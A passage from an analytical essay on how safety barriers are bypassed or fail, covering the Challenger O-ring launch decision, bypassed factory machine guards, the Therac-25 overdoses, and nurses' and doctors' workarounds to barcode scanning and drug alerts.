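Mulloy did not accept the reasoning. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He argued that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

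Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch again. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said a management decision was needed and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that there was a margin of three times the worst erosion, because a ring with 3.2 mm cut out of it had sealed in a test. They also reasoned that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. But the nozzle ring had lost more than 3.2 mm nine months earlier, and NASA had formally stopped counting on the secondary ring in 1982.

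Pre-launch reviews normally required the contractor to show that its part was ready. Lund testified that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Boisjoly recalled the meeting similarly. His case rested on the soot and his judgement of what it meant, and when asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, who was on the Commission, pointed out that proof of failure was an impossible standard. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a "proof" that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of the joints on that flight.

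When Thiokol came back on the line, Marshall's shuttle manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. He and Mulloy did not tell headquarters or the program manager in Houston about the dispute. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the conference, as the Commission noted in *The Silent Safety Program*.

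Accounts differ on how far the schedule influenced the decision. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly thought they were under heavy pressure to launch. Mason said the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him. All three accounts date from after the accident, when each witness had a reputation to protect.

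### The flights left off the chart

During the call, someone objected that soot had also got past the rings on a flight in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. Temperature did not seem to explain damage that happened in both warm and cold weather.

According to the Commission, the managers based this argument only on flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common on colder flights. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. The Commission also counted launches by air temperature and found damage on 4 of the 21 at 61°F or above and on every colder one. The first count fits the table only for field joints, because nozzle rings were also damaged on most of the warm flights in 1985.

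Leak-check pressure doesn't seem to account for the pattern, even though all four cold flights took place after crews had started testing field joints at 200 pounds. Of the 15 flights at that pressure, all four cold ones had field-joint damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the six damaged ones about once in 90 times. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because anyone who calculates it now already knows the results when choosing the line between warm and cold.

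Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, so nobody at the conference was suppressing a known result. Thiokol's engineers had the figures they needed to support their argument, but apparently did not think to include the flights without O-ring damage.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

In an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mainly from working engineers, to about 1 in 100,000, mainly from managers. Twenty-four flights without a loss were little evidence for the managers' figure, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a run was about 79%.

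Suppose that each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that the record leaves reasonably open, we can set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The 95% upper bound on the shuttle's loss rate was about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight, so the flight record did not rule out a risk far higher than even the engineers believed.

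It also did little to settle the disagreement. At a loss rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. At 1 in 100,000 it is about 99.98%. The record is therefore only about 1.27 times likelier on the managers' estimate. Someone who had begun by thinking the two estimates equally probable should have moved from 50% to 56% in favour of the managers. It would have taken about 300 safe flights to make the record 20 times likelier on their estimate than on the engineers', and NASA had flown nine times in 1985. (NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, the second being Columbia in 2003, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.)

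The assumption that all flights were alike made Mulloy's argument look stronger than it was. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, and the coldest point on the joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C). Twenty-four flights in warmer conditions, or even two hundred, could not show much about how a joint would perform at that temperature.

The damaged O-rings were more informative than the safe landings. Feynman objected to treating the damage as evidence of a safety margin. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode either. During the hearings he compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round makes the next seem safer.

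### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan concluded from documents at the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. She had been looking for a case of organizational misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's report had led her to expect managers who knew the launch was dangerous and broke the rules to stay on schedule. Sociologists call such people "amoral calculators". After reading the documents underlying the report, she concluded that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used.

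Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to accept the damage. They would find a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring, formally acknowledge the increased risk, analyse it, decide that it was acceptable, and fly. The next time, they started from that decision. They now treated the departure from the design as a known condition with a documented justification, and new damage had to look worse than the old to alarm them. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She also stressed that the warnings looked much less clear at the time than they do now. Some were ambiguous, some came between flights with no damage, and some came so often that they seemed routine.

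The second part of her theory explains why this seemed reasonable to the people doing it. NASA had promised frequent flights on a limited budget, and staff had come to treat cost and schedule as ordinary conditions of engineering work. She called this the culture of production. Staff had to justify delays, without anyone having to choose the schedule over the crew. They also respected procedure and quantitative evidence, as part of the same culture, which put Boisjoly at a disadvantage because he could support his strong opinion only with blackened grease.

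Vaughan's third element, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's structure keeps people from understanding what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything. Specialists work separately, and reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall, with the finding that low temperature had made leakage more likely. The issue reached headquarters as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

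The Commission blamed a flawed decision process, poor communication, and a tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems to itself, without calling anyone an amoral calculator. It thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the people in charge had known all the facts. Vaughan's theory gives reason to be less confident of that. The August 1985 briefing supports her, because headquarters heard the history of the damage in detail and the flights continued. The launch director's testimony that he would have stopped the launch is some evidence for the Commission, but that is easier to say after an accident.

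The amoral-calculator view fits the evidence less well than either of the others. Hardy said on the call that he would not launch if Thiokol objected, which someone determined to launch whatever the risk would be unlikely to say. The managers also had a great deal to lose if the shuttle was destroyed. Still, they could have sincerely believed the joint was safe while being under pressure to believe it. Writers who have since applied Vaughan's theory to other organizations, including AI companies, can easily overlook this point and use "normalization of deviance" as a euphemism for recklessness.

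### Did the managers follow the rules?

Vaughan argues that NASA's managers followed the rules. If she is right, the barrier failed without anyone going around it, and Challenger differs from the more ordinary cases in which people break rules to defeat a barrier for the sake of output.

Much of the evidence favours her. The rules required a waiver for every Criticality 1 part, so granting one did not break them. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. The motor's specification gave a range of 40°F to 90°F, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that evening that nobody should fly below it. Mulloy answered that the range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was within it. McDonald called this reading "asinine", because a huge mass of propellant would barely cool even in extreme cold. McDonald was probably right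 about the engineering, but Mulloy was following the specification as written.

Marshall did break a rule about the launch constraint, though. NASA's problem-reporting requirements required project offices to tell the program manager's office in Houston about any launch constraint, and the Commission pointed out that Marshall had not. The omission mattered because it kept Houston from questioning any of the six waivers. It may not have been deliberate. The requirements were scattered across many documents, people disagreed about which applied, and a 1983 revision had greatly reduced what Marshall had to report. Chernobyl's operators also had inconsistent rules, and in both cases it is sometimes impossible to say whether people obeyed them.

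So Vaughan's finding seems largely right, with an important exception. Whether the barrier was bypassed also depends on how one defines a launch constraint. Mulloy's six waivers look like authorized bypasses under Marshall's written definition, but as he understood the constraint, he met it each time by presenting the data.

For the joint as a whole, "redefined" is more accurate. At first, no hot gas was supposed to reach the rings. Later, erosion was acceptable if it was less than a test ring had survived, and eventually if it was within past experience. A standard based on past experience can't stop a gradual decline, because each damaged flight that returns safely extends that experience and, in Rasmussen's terms, moves the marker along with the drift.

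Even this weakened standard gave a reason to stop on 27 January because, as the engineers argued, no shuttle had flown with its joints nearly so cold. Mulloy pointed to two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but neither used a real joint. Normalization explains well why the shuttle was still flying with damaged seals in 1986, but production pressure and the reversed burden of proof probably mattered more in the managers' decision that night to go beyond their own experience.

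The teleconference is also the only point where we can apply James's test, because only then did someone clearly stand in the way of the launch. Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's reasons for refusing, and Thiokol then withdrew its refusal. The managers did not overrule Thiokol or look for someone else to approve the launch. Mason came closest to taking another route when he took the question away from the engineers, who would not agree, and gave it to managers, who did. Mason and Lund remembered this as a calm discussion of uncertain facts, and it may have seemed that way to them.

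If Thiokol had held to its refusal, the crew would probably have survived that launch. The Commission reported that in tests after the accident, a ring squeezed as tightly as the failed one consistently sealed without leaking only at 55°F or above. But soot had got past field-joint rings even at 75°F. A delay for warmer weather would have left the same joint on the next flight, and the managers would have had one more safe flight to cite.

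## Bypassed machine guards and the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

Inquiries into disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger can show how a barrier failed, but not how often people defeat barriers when nothing goes wrong. Factory machines are better evidence of how often this happens, because there are many of them and workers deal with their guards every day. Many guards have an interlock, a device that stops the machine from running in dangerous conditions, such as when the door in front of a spinning tool is open.

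### How often people bypass machine guards

The best-known figures on bypassed guards come from Germany, where accident investigators suspected that people were deliberately disabling guards, but accident statistics did not record it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, tried to supply the missing data for HVBG, the association of industrial accident insurers. In 2004 they gave a short questionnaire to people who worked in metalworking firms or inspected them, and 940 replied. About 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were attending training courses.

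On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were out of action, permanently or some of the time. The company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. The 37% is an average of opinions because nobody counted the devices, but many of these people see a lot of machines.

The respondents also blamed bypassing for nearly a quarter of all work accidents, which seems too high. HVBG's statistics for 1996 to 2000 contain about 677,000 machine accidents. In 41% of them someone was operating or controlling the machine, and Apfeld and colleagues expected the accidents due to bypassing to be in this group. Even if the respondents meant a quarter of machine accidents only, bypassing would have to explain around 60% of the group. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a later figure from Apfeld of more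 than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany in 2008. That is about 7% of the yearly average for machine accidents in the older statistics. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but this share is probably nearer the truth than the respondents' estimate.

DGUV, HVBG's successor, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. Most (57%) thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years.

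It isn't clear that bypassing became less common between the two surveys. The first estimated that 37% of devices in metalworking were bypassed, while the second estimated that 27% of machines across all industries had a bypassed safeguard. For wood and metal companies alone, the second estimate was 39.6% of machines. Even if the respondents' 27% estimate was double the true figure, about one machine in seven would have a bypassed safeguard. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* also cites a Swiss survey that found bypassed devices in half of 300 companies.

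### What the workers gain

Time was the most common explanation in the 2004 survey. Working faster, pressure to perform and higher output together made up 43% of the reasons people gave, and convenience another 15%.

Apfeld and colleagues also had inspectors fill in a longer questionnaire about each machine where they found a bypass or staff pointed one out, 202 machines in all. About a quarter of the operators said that the bypass made work faster or more productive. A similar share wanted to see the work better, which presumably also helps them spoil fewer parts. Most operators (83%) thought the bypass benefited the company. About 60% of respondents said that their company tolerated bypassing, and 14% said that their company expected it.

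On many of the machines, workers bypassed a safeguard because the designer had made the job impossible with it in place. Of the 100 machines that people ran in automatic mode with a safeguard bypassed, 60 had no safe way for a worker to step in by hand when the job required it. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines with bypasses in other modes, such as set-up.

Inspectors and operators disagreed about the danger of bypassing guards. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated it 4.23 on average, and operators 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues attributed the difference to experience: someone who does a thing a thousand times without injury concludes that it is safe. This is close to normalization of deviance, though without NASA's formal reviews. The records fit the operators' experience, since about 80% of the machines had no recorded accident or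 near miss, but as with the shuttle's 24 safe flights, this could not rule out a serious risk. The other 20% don't prove that bypassing causes accidents, because the sample contained no machines with intact guards for comparison, and the team warned that bypassing was not the sole cause in every case.

Later evidence on managers has a similar weakness. In the 2020–2022 survey, half the respondents knew of a bypass that a superior was aware of. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. DGUV takes this as a sign of how much managers' behaviour matters. That may be right, but managers also find out about some bypasses through accidents.

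HSE's list of design features suggests that workers bypass the safeguards that get in their way most. The later survey is consistent with this: 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which interrupt the work less. However, the earlier study had found that door switches were easy to defeat, which may partly explain the difference.

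Neither survey covered what people did when a bypass stopped working, which James's test requires. Apfeld and colleagues predicted that making a guard harder to defeat would only change how people defeated it, as long as the machine could not do its job with the guard working. Some workers had spent up to three hours on a bypass, but the average was 12 minutes, and about three-quarters of the bypasses needed no special tool or purchase. Most of the guards were so easy to bypass that we can infer little about how persistent the workers would have been if it had been harder.

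When workers disabled a safeguard for a particular task, they left it disabled for automatic running afterwards in 69% of cases, although they could usually have restored it quickly. The desire for more output explains why they disabled the safeguard better than it explains why they left it disabled.

### How ISO 14119 assesses the incentive

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the third edition of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. The 2013 edition already had an annex to help designers identify reasons for defeating an interlock. The annex's method came from the German insurers' research institute, which now also offers it as a web application, DGUV's *MaSeM*. The method is based on the premise in DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) that people generally leave a guard alone if it doesn't hinder their work, because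 they would gain nothing by bypassing it.

An assessor who knows the machine lists the tasks people do on it, such as loading material, setting up, clearing a jam and cleaning. For each task, the assessor notes which operating mode the worker should use and whether the task can be done in that mode with the interlock working. If it can't, the worker has an obvious reason to defeat the interlock. If it can, the assessor considers what the worker would still gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view or less effort. *Stop manipulation*, a poster by the safety equipment maker Pilz, has a table based on the standard that rates each gain as none, minor or substantial.

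If there is an incentive to defeat the interlock, the designer should try to remove that incentive by changing the design or adding an operating mode. If that isn't possible, the designer should make the interlock harder to defeat. Incentives need to be assessed for each task because a guard that causes no trouble in normal production may be a serious obstacle when something jams. In the 2020–2022 survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeated safeguards, and 52% named set-up and adjustment.

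The ratings are judgements, and there is little evidence on how well they predict what workers do. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial in which five safety practitioners used a related tool to assess 37 activities on 18 machines in Quebec. They gave the tool a satisfaction score of 82%, which suggests that it is usable but not that it reduces bypassing.

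### Setting up a milling machine

Apfeld and colleagues examined one machine whose guard made a task impossible. A company used a computer-controlled machining centre from 2001 to finish large, one-off moulds. Before cutting, the operator had to steer the tool by hand to a starting point inside a recess in the mould. The cutter had to turn at at least 5,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), or it would break when it touched the metal.

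| Way of working | Door | Spindle speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | Shut | Full | The operator cannot see the cutter well enough |
| Set-up mode | Open | At most 50 rpm | The cutter breaks on contact |
| Interlock bypassed | Open | Full | The task is possible, without protection |
| Additional set-up mode | Open | Reduced, and only while the operator holds down a switch | The task is possible if the limit allows 5,000 rpm |

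The guard made the operator's task impossible, so someone had disabled the door interlock. The operator needed the door open only to find the starting point and could then have shut it for the rest of the roughly five-hour job. But the bypass was permanent, so the machine could run at full speed with the door open at any time.

The team considered several ways to remove the motive for bypassing the guard. Probes could find the edges of the mould automatically, but writing a new program for each one-off mould would cost too much, and the probes might not be accurate enough. A camera behind the closed door would get dirty and not show depth. The additional mode in the table looked better, and the product standard already provided for it, but the machine would have needed a new control system. The company should have ordered the mode with the machine to keep the cost down.

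The company preferred a "process monitoring" mode, which is similar but doesn't require the operator to hold a switch. Apfeld and colleagues wanted the company to try all the other options first, because this mode is more dangerous. They also noted that people often misused it. Without discipline from operators and supervisors, it can quickly become the only mode anyone uses. An official mode with less protection removes the reason to tamper with the interlock, but workers can then use that mode as a shortcut.

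### The interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked

Workers sometimes bypass a machine's guards, but designers can also leave a guard out, and the people using the machine may not know it is missing. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

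The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, and a filter then spread the radiation evenly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

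The earlier Therac-20 had independent electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which came from the older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, but the analysis left out software errors.

The machine often stopped during treatment and displayed "Malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. After many of these stops, the operator could resume by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. Hospital staff similarly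 get used to software warnings. AECL had provided the key for resuming treatment after these stops, however, so the operators were not bypassing anything when they pressed it.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake, then changed the entry to electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed corrections that she completed in that time. The machine delivered a beam of X-ray strength without the target in place, then stopped with "Malfunction 54" and a reading that indicated an underdose. She pressed the key to continue, and it fired again. Production pressure may have contributed slightly. Operators had complained that entering treatment data took too long, so AECL had let them copy values with the return key, which made it easier to finish a correction within eight seconds.

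AECL had received three reports of injuries by then, and its replies gave the clinics little reason to stop using the machine.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Could not reproduce the fault. Blamed a switch on the turntable, and claimed that its changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
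| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Replied that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Could not reproduce the fault, and suggested an electric shock |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Confirmed the fault after the hospital's physicist and the operator had reproduced it. Told users to disable the key for moving back to correct an entry |
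| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Found a different software fault |

AECL's engineers may well have believed these answers. They could not make the machine fail, partly because the Tyler fault appeared only when someone typed quickly. But they treated their failure to reproduce the overdose as evidence that it had not happened, so the hospitals had to prove that it had, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

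The hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25 would probably have prevented the Tyler overdoses. After those accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same software fault in a Therac-20, where it had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers. The older machine's independent circuits kept the beam from harming anyone. Investigators rarely have such a good comparison for deciding whether an intact barrier would have worked. Refusing to resume treatment after a malfunction would have helped less, because the machine in Tyler displayed its message only after the first overdose. Stopping then could have spared the patient the second one.

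AECL's motive for leaving out the hardware interlocks is less certain. Leveson and Turner observed that companies were increasingly deciding that such interlocks were not worth the expense, or were trusting software more than they should. Either could explain AECL's choice, but only the first involves giving up safety to save money. Also, no one at the clinics removed a barrier or had to look for a way past one. The Therac-25 therefore supports the claim about workarounds less well than the bypassed factory guards do, even though it did far more harm than most of them.

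The second fault at Yakima showed why correcting one programming error was not enough. A counter in the software periodically returned to zero, and whenever it did, the program skipped a check on the turntable's position. In 1987, under pressure from American and Canadian regulators, AECL agreed to add hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. It also required operators to re-enter the treatment settings before restarting after a dose-related stop. That protects against a habit of pressing one key, but it also makes each false alarm take longer to clear, so the machine would have to produce fewer of them to keep the new safeguard from becoming another obstacle.

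## Medication scanning and alert overrides in hospitals

The surveys of machine guards depended on estimates because factories keep no record of who has disabled a door switch. But when a nurse or doctor overrides a warning, hospital software usually records the drug, the patient and the reason given. Researchers have also followed nurses on their rounds and seen workarounds that the logs did not record.

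### What the scanner checks

Hospitals are less likely to catch a mistake made when a nurse gives a drug than one made earlier, such as when a doctor prescribes it, because few checks remain by then. Bar-code medication administration (BCMA) adds a check at the bedside. The nurse scans a staff badge and the barcodes on each drug package and the patient's wristband. The software compares these with the patient's electronic medication record, which lists what the doctor ordered, and should warn the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong.

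Barcode medication administration (BCMA) systems have an authorized bypass built in. When the system warns of a mistake, the nurse can correct it or override the warning and enter a reason. The nurse can also use an override when a barcode won't scan, so that a torn label doesn't delay treatment.

### Nurses' workarounds

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found 15 types of workaround in a study of a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses giving drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the barcode systems, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals.

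| Kind of workaround | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step | 7 | Giving a drug without scanning the patient's wristband |
| Doing steps out of order | 1 | Recording a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it |
| Adding or changing a step | 7 | Scanning a spare copy of the patient's barcode |

The team listed 31 probable causes, which involved the technology, the task, the organization, the patient or the surroundings. Batteries died, carts were too big for patients' rooms, and patients chewed their wristbands or were asleep. On some drug packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it.

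Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. They gave a barcode that would not scan as the reason for about 77% of the drug overrides, and another 16% involved drugs without a readable barcode. They recorded that scanning was slower or harder than another method in only 35 of nearly 32,000 cases. The log therefore contains little evidence of production pressure, but nurses supplied the reasons themselves, and a scanning failure is easier to report than being in a hurry. Based on all their evidence, Koppel and colleagues attributed most of the workarounds to efforts to save time.

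The spare barcodes fit the claim about workarounds best. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts and supply cupboards, and some wore several on a sleeve, which let them complete the electronic record without going to the bedside to scan. This passes James's test more clearly than anything in the factory surveys, because nurses who could not conveniently reach a wristband found another way to the same end. An override shows up in the log, but scanning a barcode on a door frame leaves a false record that looks like a correct check of the patient's identity.

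That may be one reason observers find many more workarounds than appear in the logs. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) reports workarounds in 66% of the drug administrations observed in Dutch hospitals. The most common was not scanning at all. The figure isn't directly comparable with the American override rates, since the hospitals differed and the Dutch team counted more kinds of behaviour.

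Workarounds were associated with medication errors in the Dutch hospitals, but this does not show how many errors scanning would have prevented, because short staffing might increase both. Doses that nurses did not give made up 78% of the errors. Only 14% were unordered drugs or wrong doses, which scanning is well suited to catch.

The evidence that the check works when nurses use it is better. In the year to May 2007, the four East Coast hospitals logged 23,828 mismatch warnings after which the nurse apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding. Some of those mistakes would presumably have been harmless, and Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm. Still, a nurse who scans a copied barcode on the wrong patient's door gives up the protection of the check.

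### How often doctors override drug alerts

Doctors have a similar safeguard in prescribing software, which may warn that a patient is allergic to a drug, that two drugs interact dangerously, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates ranging from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts during 2020.

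Many of these overrides were good decisions. Poly and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. The clinicians judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The lowest figure for allergy alerts was 63.4%, while the figures for drug interaction alerts ranged from zero to 95%. Clinicians within each study mostly agreed, so the spread probably reflects differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria.

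The override rate also includes some alerts that worked. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override a warning and then order an ECG because of it. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. That is a good reason if they did it, but the override log alone isn't enough to confirm that they did.

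Overriding an alert can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors accepted only 40% of the remaining 24,849. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, inappropriate overrides may be less common among doctors in general.

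### Why people stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue is a gradual decline in clinicians' response to a type of alert they have seen many times, according to the definition quoted in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025). People who approve the actions of AI agents can develop a similar habit, called approval fatigue. Much of the decline in clinicians' response could come from learning that the alerts are rarely useful, rather than from tiredness. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients at risk of suicide. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list triggers it, rather than the diagnosis at admission, and nurses cannot act on it from within the alert.

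Even good software can produce mostly false alarms when harmful orders are rare. Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders, ten of which would harm a patient. The software flags nine of those ten, and also 91 of the 990 safe orders. It has classified about 90% of each kind correctly, but only nine of its 100 alerts are for harmful orders.

Let *p* be the share of alerts that are true, *B* the benefit of catching a true one, and *c* the cost of reading an alert properly. Reading is worthwhile if

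*p* × *B* > *c*, or equivalently *B* > *c*/*p*.

If reading takes two minutes and *p* is 0.09, then *B* has to be worth more than about 22 minutes. A doctor who believes that a typical missed alert means ten minutes of extra work later, perhaps to correct a dose, therefore saves time by ignoring all the alerts. If the hospital removes 70 false alerts of every 100 alerts, 30 remain and nine of them are true. The threshold falls to just under seven minutes, and a doctor with the same belief now saves time by reading them.

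The doctor may greatly underestimate *B*. If one true alert in a hundred concerns a fatal mistake, the average benefit is much greater than ten minutes, and the hospital should want doctors to read every alert. But one doctor may work for a long time without seeing such a case, and a pharmacist may catch the mistake first. Ignoring alerts can therefore keep seeming reasonable to each doctor even though it is a bad policy for the hospital.

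Real data fit this account but also have other explanations. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert raised the likelihood of an override. Some of these alerts appeared when doctors renewed a prescription that the patient had already tolerated, so overriding them may have been good judgement. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that once doctors form the habit of overriding alerts, they may also override true ones.

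### Removing alerts, and adding new ones

One remedy is to remove the least useful alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria. The number of alerts fell by 75%, and doctors accepted the system more readily. If no clinically significant alerts were lost, which is a large assumption, their share would have risen from about one in 12 to one in three. Doctors' greater acceptance of the system also doesn't show that fewer patients were injured.

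Some alerts have little to do with safety. In the hospital survey reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, the second most disliked alert warned that prescribing more than seven drugs would reduce the hospital's reimbursement. The government introduced this rule to discourage excessive prescribing, but an alert about reimbursement takes up as much of a physician's attention as one about an allergy.

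Hospitals are also adding machine-learning alerts, which have the same difficulty with rare events. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of a model that hundreds of American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, its area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.82 and 0.92, meaning it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 82% to 92% of the time. Even so, staff received a great many alerts, and few were true. In a model for long-stay intensive-care patients, at best about 21 of every 100 alerts were true, according to *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness*.

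The validation study of Epic's sepsis model recommended ways of silencing alerts, but silencing can also hide important ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* used data from one regional health system to simulate letting staff mute the model's alerts for a time. With muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off false alarms early in their stay, and muting those alarms also suppressed later alerts, when treatment was more urgent. Many hospitals do allow this kind of muting, an authorized bypass that could disable the barrier for the patients who need it most.

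Other systems produce a higher share of true alerts. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes a method that flags unusual treatment decisions. The share of its alerts that were true ranged from 25% for the weakest to 66% for the strongest. The paper reports that this is better than the rate for drug alerts, but it assumes that every overridden drug alert was false. The chart reviews show that this assumption is often wrong, so the method's advantage is smaller than it appears.

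The same problem affects proposals to learn from overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that developers could train medical AI on the preferences that clinicians' overrides reveal, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses software that learns how each doctor responds to alerts and suppresses them accordingly. If a tired doctor has been wrongly dismissing warnings about a dangerous drug combination, such software could learn to stop showing them. Developers would need an independent way to tell good overrides from bad ones.

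*From Sentiment to Signal* suggests agreeing on an alert budget with staff before anyone trains a model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive-care unit accepts at most two alerts a day, and at least one in three must be worth acting on. Such a budget accounts for staff's limited attention, but they still have to decide which true cases they are willing to miss.

### Do workarounds keep patients safe?

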